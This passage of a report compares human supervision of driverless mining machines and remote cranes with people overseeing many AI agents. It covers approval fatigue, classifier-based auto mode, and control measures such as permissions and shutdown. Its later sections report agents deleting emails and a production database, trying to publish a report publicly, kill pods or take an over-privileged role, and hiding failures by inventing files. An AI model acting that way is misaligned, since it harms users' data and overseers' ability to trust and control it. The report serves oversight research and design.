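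Burgess-Limerick and colleagues give no alarm counts from before and after the change at Northparkes, so it isn't clear how much the change helped. Supervisors may also have missed other critical alarms. Somebody noticed this one, probably because of its potentially serious consequences, but a supervisor who dismissed a critical message might never have realized it if no harm followed.

### Relying on the system to notice

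At the other loader mine, Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues found supervisors who relied on the system to highlight every abnormal situation. The system showed warnings on the screen but had no audible alarms. When the researchers asked which alerts mattered in normal work, supervisors commonly named camera and sensor faults, but not all of them mentioned environmental conditions.

Relying on alerts is risky because some dangers produce no alert in time, as with the reversing dozer at Wilpinjong. Adding alerts could help, but each trivial one makes habituation more likely. Northparkes could safely remove messages that only engineers needed. A mine whose supervisors depend on alerts to notice trouble would have to check, before removing any, that the rest cover the serious dangers.

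Supervisors at both mines had trouble detecting wheel slip, which damages tyres. The mine that Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues visited added another camera to the rear of the loader. Northparkes added a sensor that changed the colour of the wheels in a diagram on the supervisor's screen. The camera helps only if the supervisor is looking at the right picture and recognises the slip. The coloured wheels make slip easier to recognise, but a supervisor busy with another loader could miss them too.

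Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues see the lack of sound from the loader as another weakness. Northparkes had microphones on its loaders, but supervisors left the audio off because the noise was more of a nuisance than a help. These findings are compatible because a driver can connect a change in one engine's sound with what the machine is doing, while a supervisor with three loaders would hear three engines or have to choose one. A short, distinctive sound for a serious fault might work better than continuous engine noise, but neither study tested one.

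### Network dropouts and shift handover

During their three days on site, Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues saw frequent wi-fi dropouts, which staff attributed to server problems, and the supervisors couldn't run the loaders consistently. The visit may have fallen in an unusually bad week, but the observation fits WorkSafe WA's suggestion that earlier network problems may have desensitised the field workers involved in the December 2019 near miss.

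Dropouts also give an outgoing supervisor more to explain. The next supervisor needs to know whether a stopped loader has lost its connection, has a fault or is waiting for somebody to clean its cameras. The screen may show that the loader has stopped but not what the last supervisor tried. Without that history, the next supervisor may repeat the work or restart a machine that a colleague stopped on purpose.

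Handovers at this mine varied from one supervisor to another, even though they all had the relevant information about the system and its hazards. The researchers' observations confirmed this and showed that little time was available for the briefing. Better displays alone would probably not fix the problem, since the supervisors already had the information. They may have needed more time or an agreed list of what to cover.

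Continuous running made longer briefings possible at Northparkes, but such briefings evidently don't happen automatically. Supervisors can only talk for longer if their shifts overlap, and a company has to pay two people during that time. If the machines are running anyway, a manager may see less reason to pay for the overlap.

None of these studies links a particular poor handover to an accident. Researchers could test the link by asking incoming supervisors what state each machine was in and comparing their answers with the system's log. Unlike SAGAT, this wouldn't require pausing the mine, as long as someone else watched the fleet during the questions.

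### Contact with the field

The loader supervisors felt isolated, partly because the crew underground worked a different shift. They generally spoke to people underground only about a specific task, and most of their contact was with managers, dispatchers and technicians. They had a weekly meeting before work, but some had become disengaged. Crew members had talked more when the loaders were operated manually, because they could swap jobs.

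Control room supervisors and field workers seldom talk to each other, which matters when a field worker has to fetch a loader, for example because it needs fuel. The worker has to install barriers as well as retrieve the machine, and has to know what the control room has been doing in that part of the mine, so the handoff depends on a clear conversation. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues add that rapport is especially important when a supervisor has little experience in the field.

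Distance can also change supervisors' authority. When the control room where Chirgwin worked moved from the mine to the city, controllers appeared to lose some of their power to make decisions. A supervisor who has to ask permission before acting on a field worker's warning will respond later, even when both people understand the danger.

Some coal mines avoid part of this problem by rotating people. At automated longwalls, where machines cut coal along a wide underground face, miners alternate between surface and underground shifts. This keeps their knowledge of the face up to date and spreads the sedentary work. Even with this rotation, miners told Burgess-Limerick and colleagues that the control room and the crew below sometimes had trouble communicating.

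### Remote crane supervisors

Karvonen and his colleagues studied crane work at two terminals to help design a remote control station. One of the colleagues, Haggrén, worked for Konecranes, which later sold the station. At the first terminal, drivers sat in cabs above the containers. At the second, cranes handled the stacks automatically, and supervisors in a control room loaded and unloaded road trucks.

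A remote job took about 30 seconds on average. In busy periods, jobs arrived constantly, and each could be different and came with no information about how the operation had gone so far. A driver in a cab follows the container between the stack and the truck and has time to see a problem coming, whereas the remote supervisor joins at the truck and has to understand the scene immediately.

At 30 seconds a job, one person could complete 120 jobs an hour. Spending five extra seconds looking around before each job would reduce that to about 103. A terminal that judged its supervisors by moves per hour would therefore penalise them for building situation awareness.

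Pace and timing dominated the cab drivers' work, while uncertainty played a larger part in the remote supervisors'. Video gave the supervisors a poor sense of depth, and they couldn't always use the reference points that drivers relied on to judge distance. They stressed calm and safe operation, however busy the port was. The two terminals differed in size and layout, so remote work may not explain all of the contrast.

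When a sensor failed, the system could also hand the stacking work to the supervisor. Supervisors therefore did this job mainly when something had already gone wrong, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. The interviewees at the remote terminal had handled containers for five to 22 years, so many could probably use skills they had learned before automation. Supervisors who have never worked in a cab won't have that experience.

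The researchers also warn of a "game effect", in which joysticks and screens make a supervisor lose touch with the real crane and the danger it poses. They offer this as advice to designers and don't report any accident caused by the effect. *Evaluation of user experience goal fulfillment*, from the same project, describes a test in which six crane experts tried a prototype control station in a simulator. The station didn't give them a feeling of safe operation or of being present at the crane, but it did much better at giving them a sense of control. A supervisor's confidence in the controls is therefore weak evidence that the screen shows enough of what is happening around the crane.

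*The Impacts of Different Work Locations and Levels of Automation* (2022) makes a more direct comparison, because all eight crane operators interviewed, at a terminal in Indonesia, had done both manual and remote work. They described good and bad effects of both the move to a control room and the automation itself. Their accounts can't establish whether they missed more or fewer hazards, but they make it harder to attribute the differences just to the personalities of the people in each job.

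New remote supervisors may also have to resist the habit of taking control. Ben den Otter, who moved from a crane cab to a control room in Rotterdam, said in a promotional film for ABB, "You want to take over, but you can't do that." He added that he was now used to it, as reported in Port Technology's *Watch Part Two of ABB's #RemoteCraneOperators Series*. This restraint avoids needless interventions, but a supervisor who has spent years learning it may hesitate when the crane is making a mistake.

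## Evidence on people supervising many AI agents

People who direct AI agents usually work at an ordinary computer rather than in a control room, often doing other work on the same screen while the agents run. But control passes back and forth much as it does between driverless machines and their remote supervisors. An agent stops with a question, somebody answers, and the agent carries on. Most of the evidence comes from programming, because software developers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

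### How people run several agents

The simplest way to supervise several AI agents is to open a session for each, give each a separate task, and switch between them. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at Microsoft who work this way. Most ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three, and one also handed small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. They usually started an extra session to use the time they spent waiting for another agent, but that spare time soon disappeared. A developer who ran five or six sessions said they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

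A person can also supervise a much larger number of agents by talking to a single coordinating agent, which divides the job among the others and reports back. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent had asked one question and a person had answered one a minute, the answers would have taken 167 hours, almost twice as long as the project.

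Many agents also produce approval prompts. The software pauses the agent before it runs a command that could delete files or send data somewhere, and asks a person for permission. In most calls for help the agent is stuck, but here it can carry out the step and only needs authorisation, like the shuttle in Bryan, Texas, that waits for a call centre's approval before moving off.

Software is taking over many of these decisions. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Osmani reports that a separate reviewer agent can give the final approval in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He describes the usual arrangement in the industry as handing over a task with clear limits and staying close enough to interrupt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a similar change for most subscribers to the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a model called a classifier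 sorts actions into safe and risky, lets the safe ones proceed and blocks the rest. Anthropic staff told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses it.

### How often people approve, interrupt and let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. New users interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

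Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but have switched from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt a bad action because they can't refuse it before it starts. Interruptions would therefore rise even if these users paid the same attention as those who approve every action. The figures also leave out mistakes that nobody interrupted, so they can't show whether experienced users catch a larger share.

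People most often interrupted the agent to correct it or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons. It notes that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

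The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turn length is close to what fan-out models call neglect time, and 45 seconds leaves little time to deal with a second agent. The longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. People who run several agents presumably give them the longer jobs, but these figures don't show how many sessions each person had open.

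The company's August figures are newer and less reassuring. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A plan describes the whole job, usually before the work starts, while permission prompts can interrupt the work dozens of times a day. Most prompts also concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading them.

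### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To measure it, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

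Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused only six that it would have allowed, so having them review every command as well would have raised the total to 943. Both would have allowed the remaining 110.

The testers had less to lose than most developers because they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, since they stayed the same throughout. But testers who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have been hastier than the others.

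Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

A similar decline may be occurring in code review, which takes place after the agent has finished. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's 2025 reviews, 11,429 in all, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on the code became 22% less frequent between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth.

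Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers most likely became habituated, much as supervisors at Northparkes got used to trivial alarms. They acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. They treat the drop in comments as evidence of less effort, but reviewers who find fewer faults will also write fewer comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) again found that approvals rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, but it used the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

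The median time between a proposal and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a growing backlog rather than slower reading. If they are right, these reviewers had a queue like the one in the truck example, and the quickest way to shorten it was to approve proposals without a close look.

### People handling several agents at once

Long and colleagues interviewed developers, who said that errors and requests for clarification needed immediate attention but were also the signals they missed most consistently. They would return to a window and find that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Cummings and Mitchell found that drones also waited unnoticed.

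Going back to an agent was difficult too. When one developer returned to the first window, they couldn't remember, or even find, the instructions they had given there. Half of the 14 developers kept written logs to help them resume work. In a survey of 16 other developers, 11 had missed changes in an agent's status and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made a decision.

Those 16 then took part in an experiment in which each worked on two small software projects for up to 20 minutes, with six tasks per project. They used ordinary tools for one project and had additional software, ParallelPilot, for the other. ParallelPilot suggested which tasks could run side by side, kept a summary of each session, and showed every agent on a dashboard, where those that needed an answer blinked yellow.

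| Measure | Ordinary tools | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Participants who finished all six tasks | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents in use at once, average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents people felt comfortable supervising in future, average | 2.56 | 4.00 |

People completed tasks 63% faster and said it was easier to keep track of the agents, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. They also didn't have to review or merge the code, which is when they would have been most likely to find mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that better tools let people keep more agents busy, but not that people can supervise more agents equally well.

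Participants chose how many agents to run, so the results can't show how much attention an extra agent takes. ParallelPilot's planner also proposed a number of windows, and some people may have opened a third because the planner suggested it. Unlike the ferry and missile experiments, none of these user studies assigned people different numbers of agents. Without such a study, nobody can say whether supervision gets worse at three agents or at ten. The ParallelPilot participants rated how easily they recovered their place, but nobody seems to have timed it.

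People can miss an agent's mistakes even when it is the only one they are supervising. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a check, and sometimes passed the checks despite a silent defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, although many were highly confident. They ran generic tests that couldn't have revealed the defect, or misread evidence of it.

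A silent defect raises no alert, just as the dozer at Wilpinjong raised none. The participants in this experiment had only one agent to watch, so dividing attention among several can't explain what they missed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a reviewer's capacity for oversight depends on the available evidence as well as workload. With one agent instead of five, a supervisor would have more time for checks but would still have to choose ones that could expose the problem.

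Warnings don't always help supervisors catch sabotage. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't thought much about the warning.

### Deletions and near misses

Public accounts of AI agent failures are less detailed than mine accident reports. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that data on real failures remains scarce. Public databases record incidents only after they become known, and companies have a reason to protect their reputations, so the most dramatic cases get most of the attention while smaller failures that companies discover internally go unreported.

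Two of the dramatic cases became known because the agents' owners wrote about them on X. In early 2026 an alignment director at Meta, who works on making AI systems behave as people intend, watched her personal agent delete her emails and couldn't stop it in time. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a popular open-source system. Earlier, a coding agent from Replit had deleted a production database, the kind a working service depends on.

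The owner in the email case was watching as the emails disappeared. Like the excavator's driver at Wilpinjong, she knew what was happening but couldn't stop it, so vigilance was not enough. Unlike the dozer, an agent deleting emails meets no physical resistance and may continue until the inbox is empty.

Anthropic describes three near misses inside the company that auto mode blocked.

- An agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
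- In a long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips.
- Somebody asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account.

No agent had reported a problem it couldn't solve. In the first case, the agent worked around an obstacle, but its solution would have leaked the report. To prevent the leak, a supervisor approving commands one at a time would have had to notice that the upload was going somewhere public. Anthropic chose these examples and doesn't list the harmful actions that auto mode missed, so the examples illustrate the danger but don't show how common it is.

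### The argument that supervising makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that this kind of supervision undermines the abilities it depends on.

They argue that an agent generates plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and that the same person has to use the agent for their own work while checking it for danger. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes the tests. Over time, people also do less of the underlying work, so their skills fade and they understand less of what they are approving, which is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents.

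Auto mode contains a small example of this problem. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. The user may not have looked at a command for hours, and now has to judge commands while the agent is behaving unusually.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on whether people approve of the results. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would make careful supervision even harder.

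Some parts of this argument have much better support from AI agents than others.

| Step in the argument | Evidence from AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People stop reading what they approve | Anthropic's test with 1,053 people; developers' own accounts | Research on alert fatigue in medicine |
| People rely on shortcuts | Studies of developers checking agents' code | Research on bias towards automated advice |
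| Skills fade | Mostly developers' own accounts | Automation research; studies of people using chatbots |
| Loss of awareness makes it harder to take over | No direct measurement | Bainbridge; Endsley and Kiris |
| Careless approvals produce worse agents | None; Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" | Studies of chatbots that flatter their users |

The claim about fading skills needs the most caution. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model, but writing an essay differs from supervising an agent. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to follow developers for a year or more and measure how well they find faults without help.

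Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people's habits to adapt. Anthropic's usage data gives the objection some support, since people changed how they supervised as they gained experience. But its testers became less careful within a single session, and months of experience may not prevent that.

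Reid and colleagues describe a related danger as "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene". Oversight saturates when material arrives faster than people can assess it, so additional prompts and logs no longer add real checking. According to research that Long and colleagues cite, coding agents produce about 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word), while an adult reads about five. One agent therefore writes six to nine times faster than its supervisor can read, and three working continuously would write 19 to 26 times faster.

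This comparison uses data about agents, but it doesn't establish the saturation point, because a good supervisor doesn't need to read everything. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, also treat human attention as the limit on oversight, for sailors reviewing an AI system's analysis of cyber threats. Their figures are for conventional security alerts. Security teams receive an average of 4,484 a day and can't act on 67% of them. Conklin and colleagues also propose, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that a sailor's surroundings predict how well they review.

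### Coordinating agents and summaries

One response is that people shouldn't supervise each agent directly. Zhou (2025) argues in *OrchVis* that the effort of directing agents one by one grows at least in proportion to their number, and that a coordinating agent can greatly reduce that effort. The claim about proportional growth comes from a survey of research on robot swarms, and it fits the experience of the supervisors at Fort Campbell.

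Zhou's design turns a request into a short list of goals. For a trip to San Francisco, these might be a flight, a hotel and an itinerary. The coordinating agent assigns the work, and the user sees progress towards each goal but not the individual steps. A verifier checks the results against the user's requirements. If the flight lands after an evening show starts, the verifier flags the conflict, pauses only the affected work and suggests fixes.

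The verifier also scores each plan by adding the share of firm requirements met to a weighted share of the preferences met. With a weight of 0.5, a plan that meets three of four firm requirements and every preference scores 0.75 + 0.5, or 1.25. A plan that meets all the firm requirements but none of the preferences scores 1, so a user who looked only at the score would choose the plan that breaks a firm requirement. OrchVis avoids this by also showing whether each goal has been achieved, but the example shows how a summary can hide what the supervisor most needs to know. Zhou had not yet tested the design with users.

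In experiments, ParallelPilot's planner and summaries helped people complete more work. Long and colleagues also cite three week-long trials of a system called DoubleAgents, in which monitoring support made agents' work easier to review and saved time, even for experts. But in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident without meaningfully improving their accuracy. That extra confidence could lead a supervisor to take on more agents than they can check.

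Mitchell and colleagues think better tools are necessary but not enough, because people rarely examine explanations in detail and the explanations can be wrong. Some agents have covered up failures by inventing files or reporting results they didn't have. A coordinating agent that relies on such a report may pass on the false information in a clear and convincing summary.

A coordinating agent can also share the weaknesses of the agents it checks. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI evaluator becomes less useful if it makes the same errors as the system it is judging. Suppose agents complete 1,000 tasks a day and get 20 wrong. A coordinating agent that misses 10% of the errors would let two through. If it runs on the same model as the other agents and misses 60% because it shares their weaknesses, it would let 12 through. The supervisor would see those 12 tasks marked as complete, as were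 the 980 done correctly.

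## Remedies used in machine fleets, and whether they suit AI agents

Mines have had more than a decade to deal with handoff failures, and most of their remedies have a counterpart for AI agents. But there is little evidence that these remedies work. Mines tend to change several things at once after an accident, and serious accidents are so rare that a year or two without one doesn't prove much. A remedy that suits a dozer may also do little for software that can finish a task in seconds.

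### Rules that leave the method to the mine

In 2015 Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum launched a code of practice for driverless mining equipment, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*. Engineering News reported that it was the first in the world (*WA introduces world's first code of practice for autonomous mining*). Mine operators, manufacturers and officials spent 18 months developing it. The code describes what a mine should achieve and mostly leaves the method open. A mine that follows the code will usually meet its legal duties, but mines can use another method that is at least as safe. Inspectors can refer to the code when they order improvements, and courts can treat it as evidence of what people knew about a risk.

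WorkSafe WA updated its web page for the code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, in February 2025, but the code itself is still the 2015 text. The state's Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety (2026) also accepts equivalent methods in its newer code on mine traffic, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*.

After the Wilpinjong collision, the NSW Resources Regulator issued a guideline, *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020). It takes several definitions from ISO 17757, the international safety standard for driverless earth-moving and mining machines. Mines must assess every foreseeable way people could encounter the machines, and the guideline lists 15 topics to consider, including cybersecurity and access to the driverless area. The only firm limit it sets is that automation must not increase the risk to workers.

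Regulators have good reasons for not writing detailed rules, since mines differ and the technology changes faster than the law. The general duty to control risks comes from a model safety law first released in 2011, which most Australian states and territories have adopted (Burns, 2022, *NSW Mine Safety Legislation*). After Wilpinjong, the NSW Resources Regulator argued that this duty grows as technology improves, and that mines should ask "why not?" add a safeguard rather than why they should. A detailed rule from 2015 might well have required the earth bank that failed at Wilpinjong, and the mine has since replaced it with something better.

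But a risk-based rule depends on each mine's own judgement. The Wilpinjong mine had decided that collision avoidance was not reasonably practicable, but installed it within about four months of the accident.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that existing guidance, including the Western Australian code, ISO 17757 and the New South Wales guideline, pays too little attention to how people and the technology work together. The documents largely support this criticism. None of the New South Wales guideline's 15 topics is devoted to the supervisor's workload, alarms or screens. The Western Australian code mentions how people respond to warnings, and a mine's project plan has to describe its central control room, but the code excludes remote operations centres, where many supervisors now work.

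The researchers would require anyone selling driverless equipment to a mine to submit a plan covering staffing, selection, training, the design of controls and displays, safety, and health. The US military already requires similar planning for its own systems. The researchers also don't want rigid, prescriptive standards, which they say are often too general, ignore trade-offs and reflect the technology in use when they were written. So they disagree with the regulators more about what a mine's risk assessment must include than about whether mines should assess their own risks.

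There are signs that the mining industry is starting to pay more attention to the people who work with automation. According to Mining Magazine, the Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry body, has said that future risk standards must consider how people's behaviour changes as automation replaces manned work. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision of equipment in autonomous function (autonomous and manned)* (2025) refers mines to a University of Queensland report on assessing the human side of automation.

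### A safe stop and a fresh confirmation

A stopped machine is safe to approach only if it stays stopped until somebody confirms that it may move, and if people nearby can tell that it will stay stopped. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's 2015 code covers much of this. It includes indicators that show a machine's mode, and procedures for "checking, clearing and acknowledging" a change of mode. It also lists the risk of restarting a vehicle remotely without adequate situation awareness.

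Four years later, two trucks set off as field workers were about to board them. The workers hadn't noticed the indicator lights. In its report on the near miss, WorkSafe WA required mines to make safe states "clearly defined and recognisable in the field", to assess the risk before letting anyone override a safety control, and to train and observe the people who board trucks. Mines also had to consider moving stopped trucks by teleoperation or having them follow another vehicle, so that nobody needs to board. These measures don't include a fresh confirmation before a truck restarts.

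Some machines already require a person to restart them. When a Wilpinjong dozer fails to move as expected, it stays stopped until the supervisor selects it and starts it again. Isolation is a stronger safeguard because the worker at the machine cuts off its power and checks that it can't move. The person in danger then controls the restart, rather than a remote supervisor. The New South Wales regulator's 2025 fact sheet lists isolation and verification as critical controls, meaning controls whose failure would greatly increase the risk. Neither regulator gives figures on how much any of these measures has helped.

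AI agents need a similar check because an approval can go out of date. Suppose somebody approves deleting a folder at 5 PM, the agent loses its connection, and a colleague saves new work there overnight. If the agent reconnects and continues, it deletes the new work too. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authorisation again at every privileged action, especially after delays, retries and handoffs. Asking a person each time would soon cause approval fatigue, so software should make the routine checks, such as whether the folder has changed, and call a person only if something has changed.

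The counterpart of isolation is revoking the agent's access to its tools, which works whatever the agent does next. But an agent can start other agents, and these may keep running after the first one has stopped. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that shutting down a coordinating agent should also shut down every agent it started. Otherwise the supervisor's screen could show a stopped agent while its work continued elsewhere, much like a parked truck that was only in exception mode.

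Stopping can itself cause damage. A truck that brakes hard on a wet ramp can start to slide. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old database and some in the new one. An agent that has paid an invoice but not recorded the payment may pay it again when it restarts. The 2015 code's definition of a safe state is useful here because it covers any condition, running or shut down, in which a hazardous event is unlikely if autonomous activity continues. For an agent, reaching a safe state might mean finishing or reversing the current payment before it stops.

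### A limit on unattended work

Wilpinjong's dozers could make 12 passes without any action by the supervisor, then had to stop until the supervisor reconnected. This limit was in place on the day of the collision but didn't prevent it.

A rough calculation suggests why. The work area was about 135 metres across. Reversing that distance at 7 km/h takes about 70 seconds, and if pushing forward takes twice as long, 12 passes take roughly 42 minutes. The excavator's driver had restarted work only ten minutes before the collision, so the limit would have had about a one-in-four chance of expiring in that time. Even then, the supervisor would have had to see the excavator on reconnecting. Shorter passes would improve the odds, but a limit like this is better suited to slow changes, such as ground that becomes rougher with each pass.

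An AI agent can have a limit on its running time, number of steps or spending. Reid and colleagues recommend time limits, so that agents left running by mistake eventually shut down, and limits on the number of agents and requests active at once. These limits contain a runaway process but are a poor way to keep a supervisor informed. An agent that runs a command every two seconds would reach a limit of 12 commands, and interrupt its supervisor, every 24 seconds.

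It makes more sense to base an agent's check-ins on the consequences of its actions than on the number of steps it has taken. An agent could edit a private copy of a project for hours without causing harm, but it would have to check in before sending its first message to a customer or after deleting ten files. This would have been difficult with the dozers because the control system could not easily distinguish one pass from another.

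### Exclusion zones and automatic stops

The New South Wales guideline distinguishes proximity detection, which only warns people, from collision avoidance, which also acts. The NSW Resources Regulator lists what Wilpinjong changed after the collision.

| Problem on the day | Change |
|---|---|
| Neither tracking system had the excavator's position | The excavator and dozers now track each other. A dozer stops automatically within 20 metres of the excavator, or if the excavator enters its slot |
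| The excavator's driver couldn't stop the dozer | Everyone who enters the area carries a device that can stop all dozers within 400 metres |
| The earth bank had a gap | Manned machines stay at least two slots away from a working dozer |
| Nobody mentioned where each dozer was | A new interchange point on the access ramp prompts drivers and the supervisor to talk when machines enter or leave |
| The area cameras shared a screen, and nobody had reset them | The cameras have their own screen, and a checklist before work includes them |

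The automatic stop is the most convincing of these remedies because it doesn't depend on anyone reacting. The driver gets an alert when a dozer is 25 metres away, but at 7 km/h the dozer reaches the 20-metre boundary less than three seconds later. Few people could react usefully in that time. The stop would very probably have prevented the 2019 collision, because the excavator drove into an active slot.

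This assessment is based on the design, because the regulator's report came out too soon to include results. The mine also no longer requires earth banks, so it now relies mainly on electronics. On the day of the collision, a broken sensor had disabled the excavator's existing tracking equipment. The new checklist should catch a sensor that is broken before work starts, but not necessarily one that breaks later. The new system also has a 30-second override for recovering a dozer that has reached the boundary. It is hard to do without such an override, but somebody could use it without knowing who is nearby.

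For AI agents, permissions serve the same purpose as an exclusion zone. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires, instead of letting it use a person's account. In Anthropic's near miss over billing access, the company's software would have had nothing to block if the agent had lacked access to the more powerful role.

Permissions can also restrict what an agent sees. In one method Reid and colleagues describe, the agent works with placeholders such as "customer 12's address". Separate software checks whether the agent may output that item and, if so, fills in the real data. The agent can prepare a letter without receiving the address, so it can't leak the address.

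Permission limits on AI agents have a weakness that a mine's fence doesn't, because an agent without permission can ask another agent that has it, and the second may treat the request as a legitimate instruction. A haul truck can't cross its boundary by sending a request to a dozer. Reid and colleagues propose narrowing the permissions each time one agent passes work to another, and checking that a person with the right authority approved the request.

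Automatic stops have better evidence than narrow permissions, because a classifier Anthropic tested blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. There is no similar figure for how much harm narrow permissions prevent. But their effect is easier to predict, since a truly read-only account can't change anything, whether or not a classifier recognises the danger.

### Fewer alarms, ranked by consequence

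Northparkes cut its alarms after a supervisor missed a critical one. Under the Western Australian code, mines should analyse alarm and error reports and consider how people respond to warnings, but the code sets no limit on how many alarms a supervisor should face.

Reid and colleagues propose ranking agents' actions by how much they need human review. Software would handle low-risk, reversible actions, and people would review those that are irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar, external or low-confidence. Confidence is the least reliable of these criteria because, as their report notes, language models' stated confidence is often inaccurate, so a mistake reported with high confidence would skip review. The type of action is a safer guide, because deleting a database is equally serious at any level of confidence.

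Anthropic's test supports letting software screen commands, but it doesn't show that people review more carefully when they see fewer of them. A company can test this by slipping known errors into the approval queue, which Reid and colleagues also recommend. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Such testing is much easier with agents than with trucks, because a mine can stage a near miss only in a simulator.

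### A cap on machines per person

Neither the Western Australian code nor the New South Wales guideline sets a maximum number of machines per supervisor. Where limits exist, mines have set them by experience. The Northparkes crews chose three loaders. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that supervisors of semi-autonomous dozers at another mine started with two and gradually worked up to four, with extensive training. The dozers' utilisation rose by 25%, but that measures output, not how well supervisors kept track of four machines.

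The Wilpinjong mine added dozers without reassessing its safeguards, which shows the risk of raising a cap. The NSW Resources Regulator later warned mines against expanding their use of driverless machines without managing the added risk.

A cap on the number of agents per person would be easy to set but would do little to limit a supervisor's workload. A truck carries roughly the same load every trip, whereas one agent might propose two changes a day and another 50. Agents can also start more agents, so a person who officially supervises three may be responsible for 30. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting the review work per person instead, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the review queue grows too long, the company slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers.

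For example, a developer who spends six hours a day on reviews, at ten minutes each, can review 36 changes. That is enough for three agents that each propose 12 changes a day. If an upgrade doubles the agents' output, the same developer can properly supervise only one and a half agents. A company that kept its cap at three agents per developer would cut the time for each review to five minutes.

Reid and colleagues would track how long approvals wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the agent. No single measure is enough, because a reviewer who approves everything in two seconds can keep waits short without checking the requests carefully.

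### One shared picture of positions and plans

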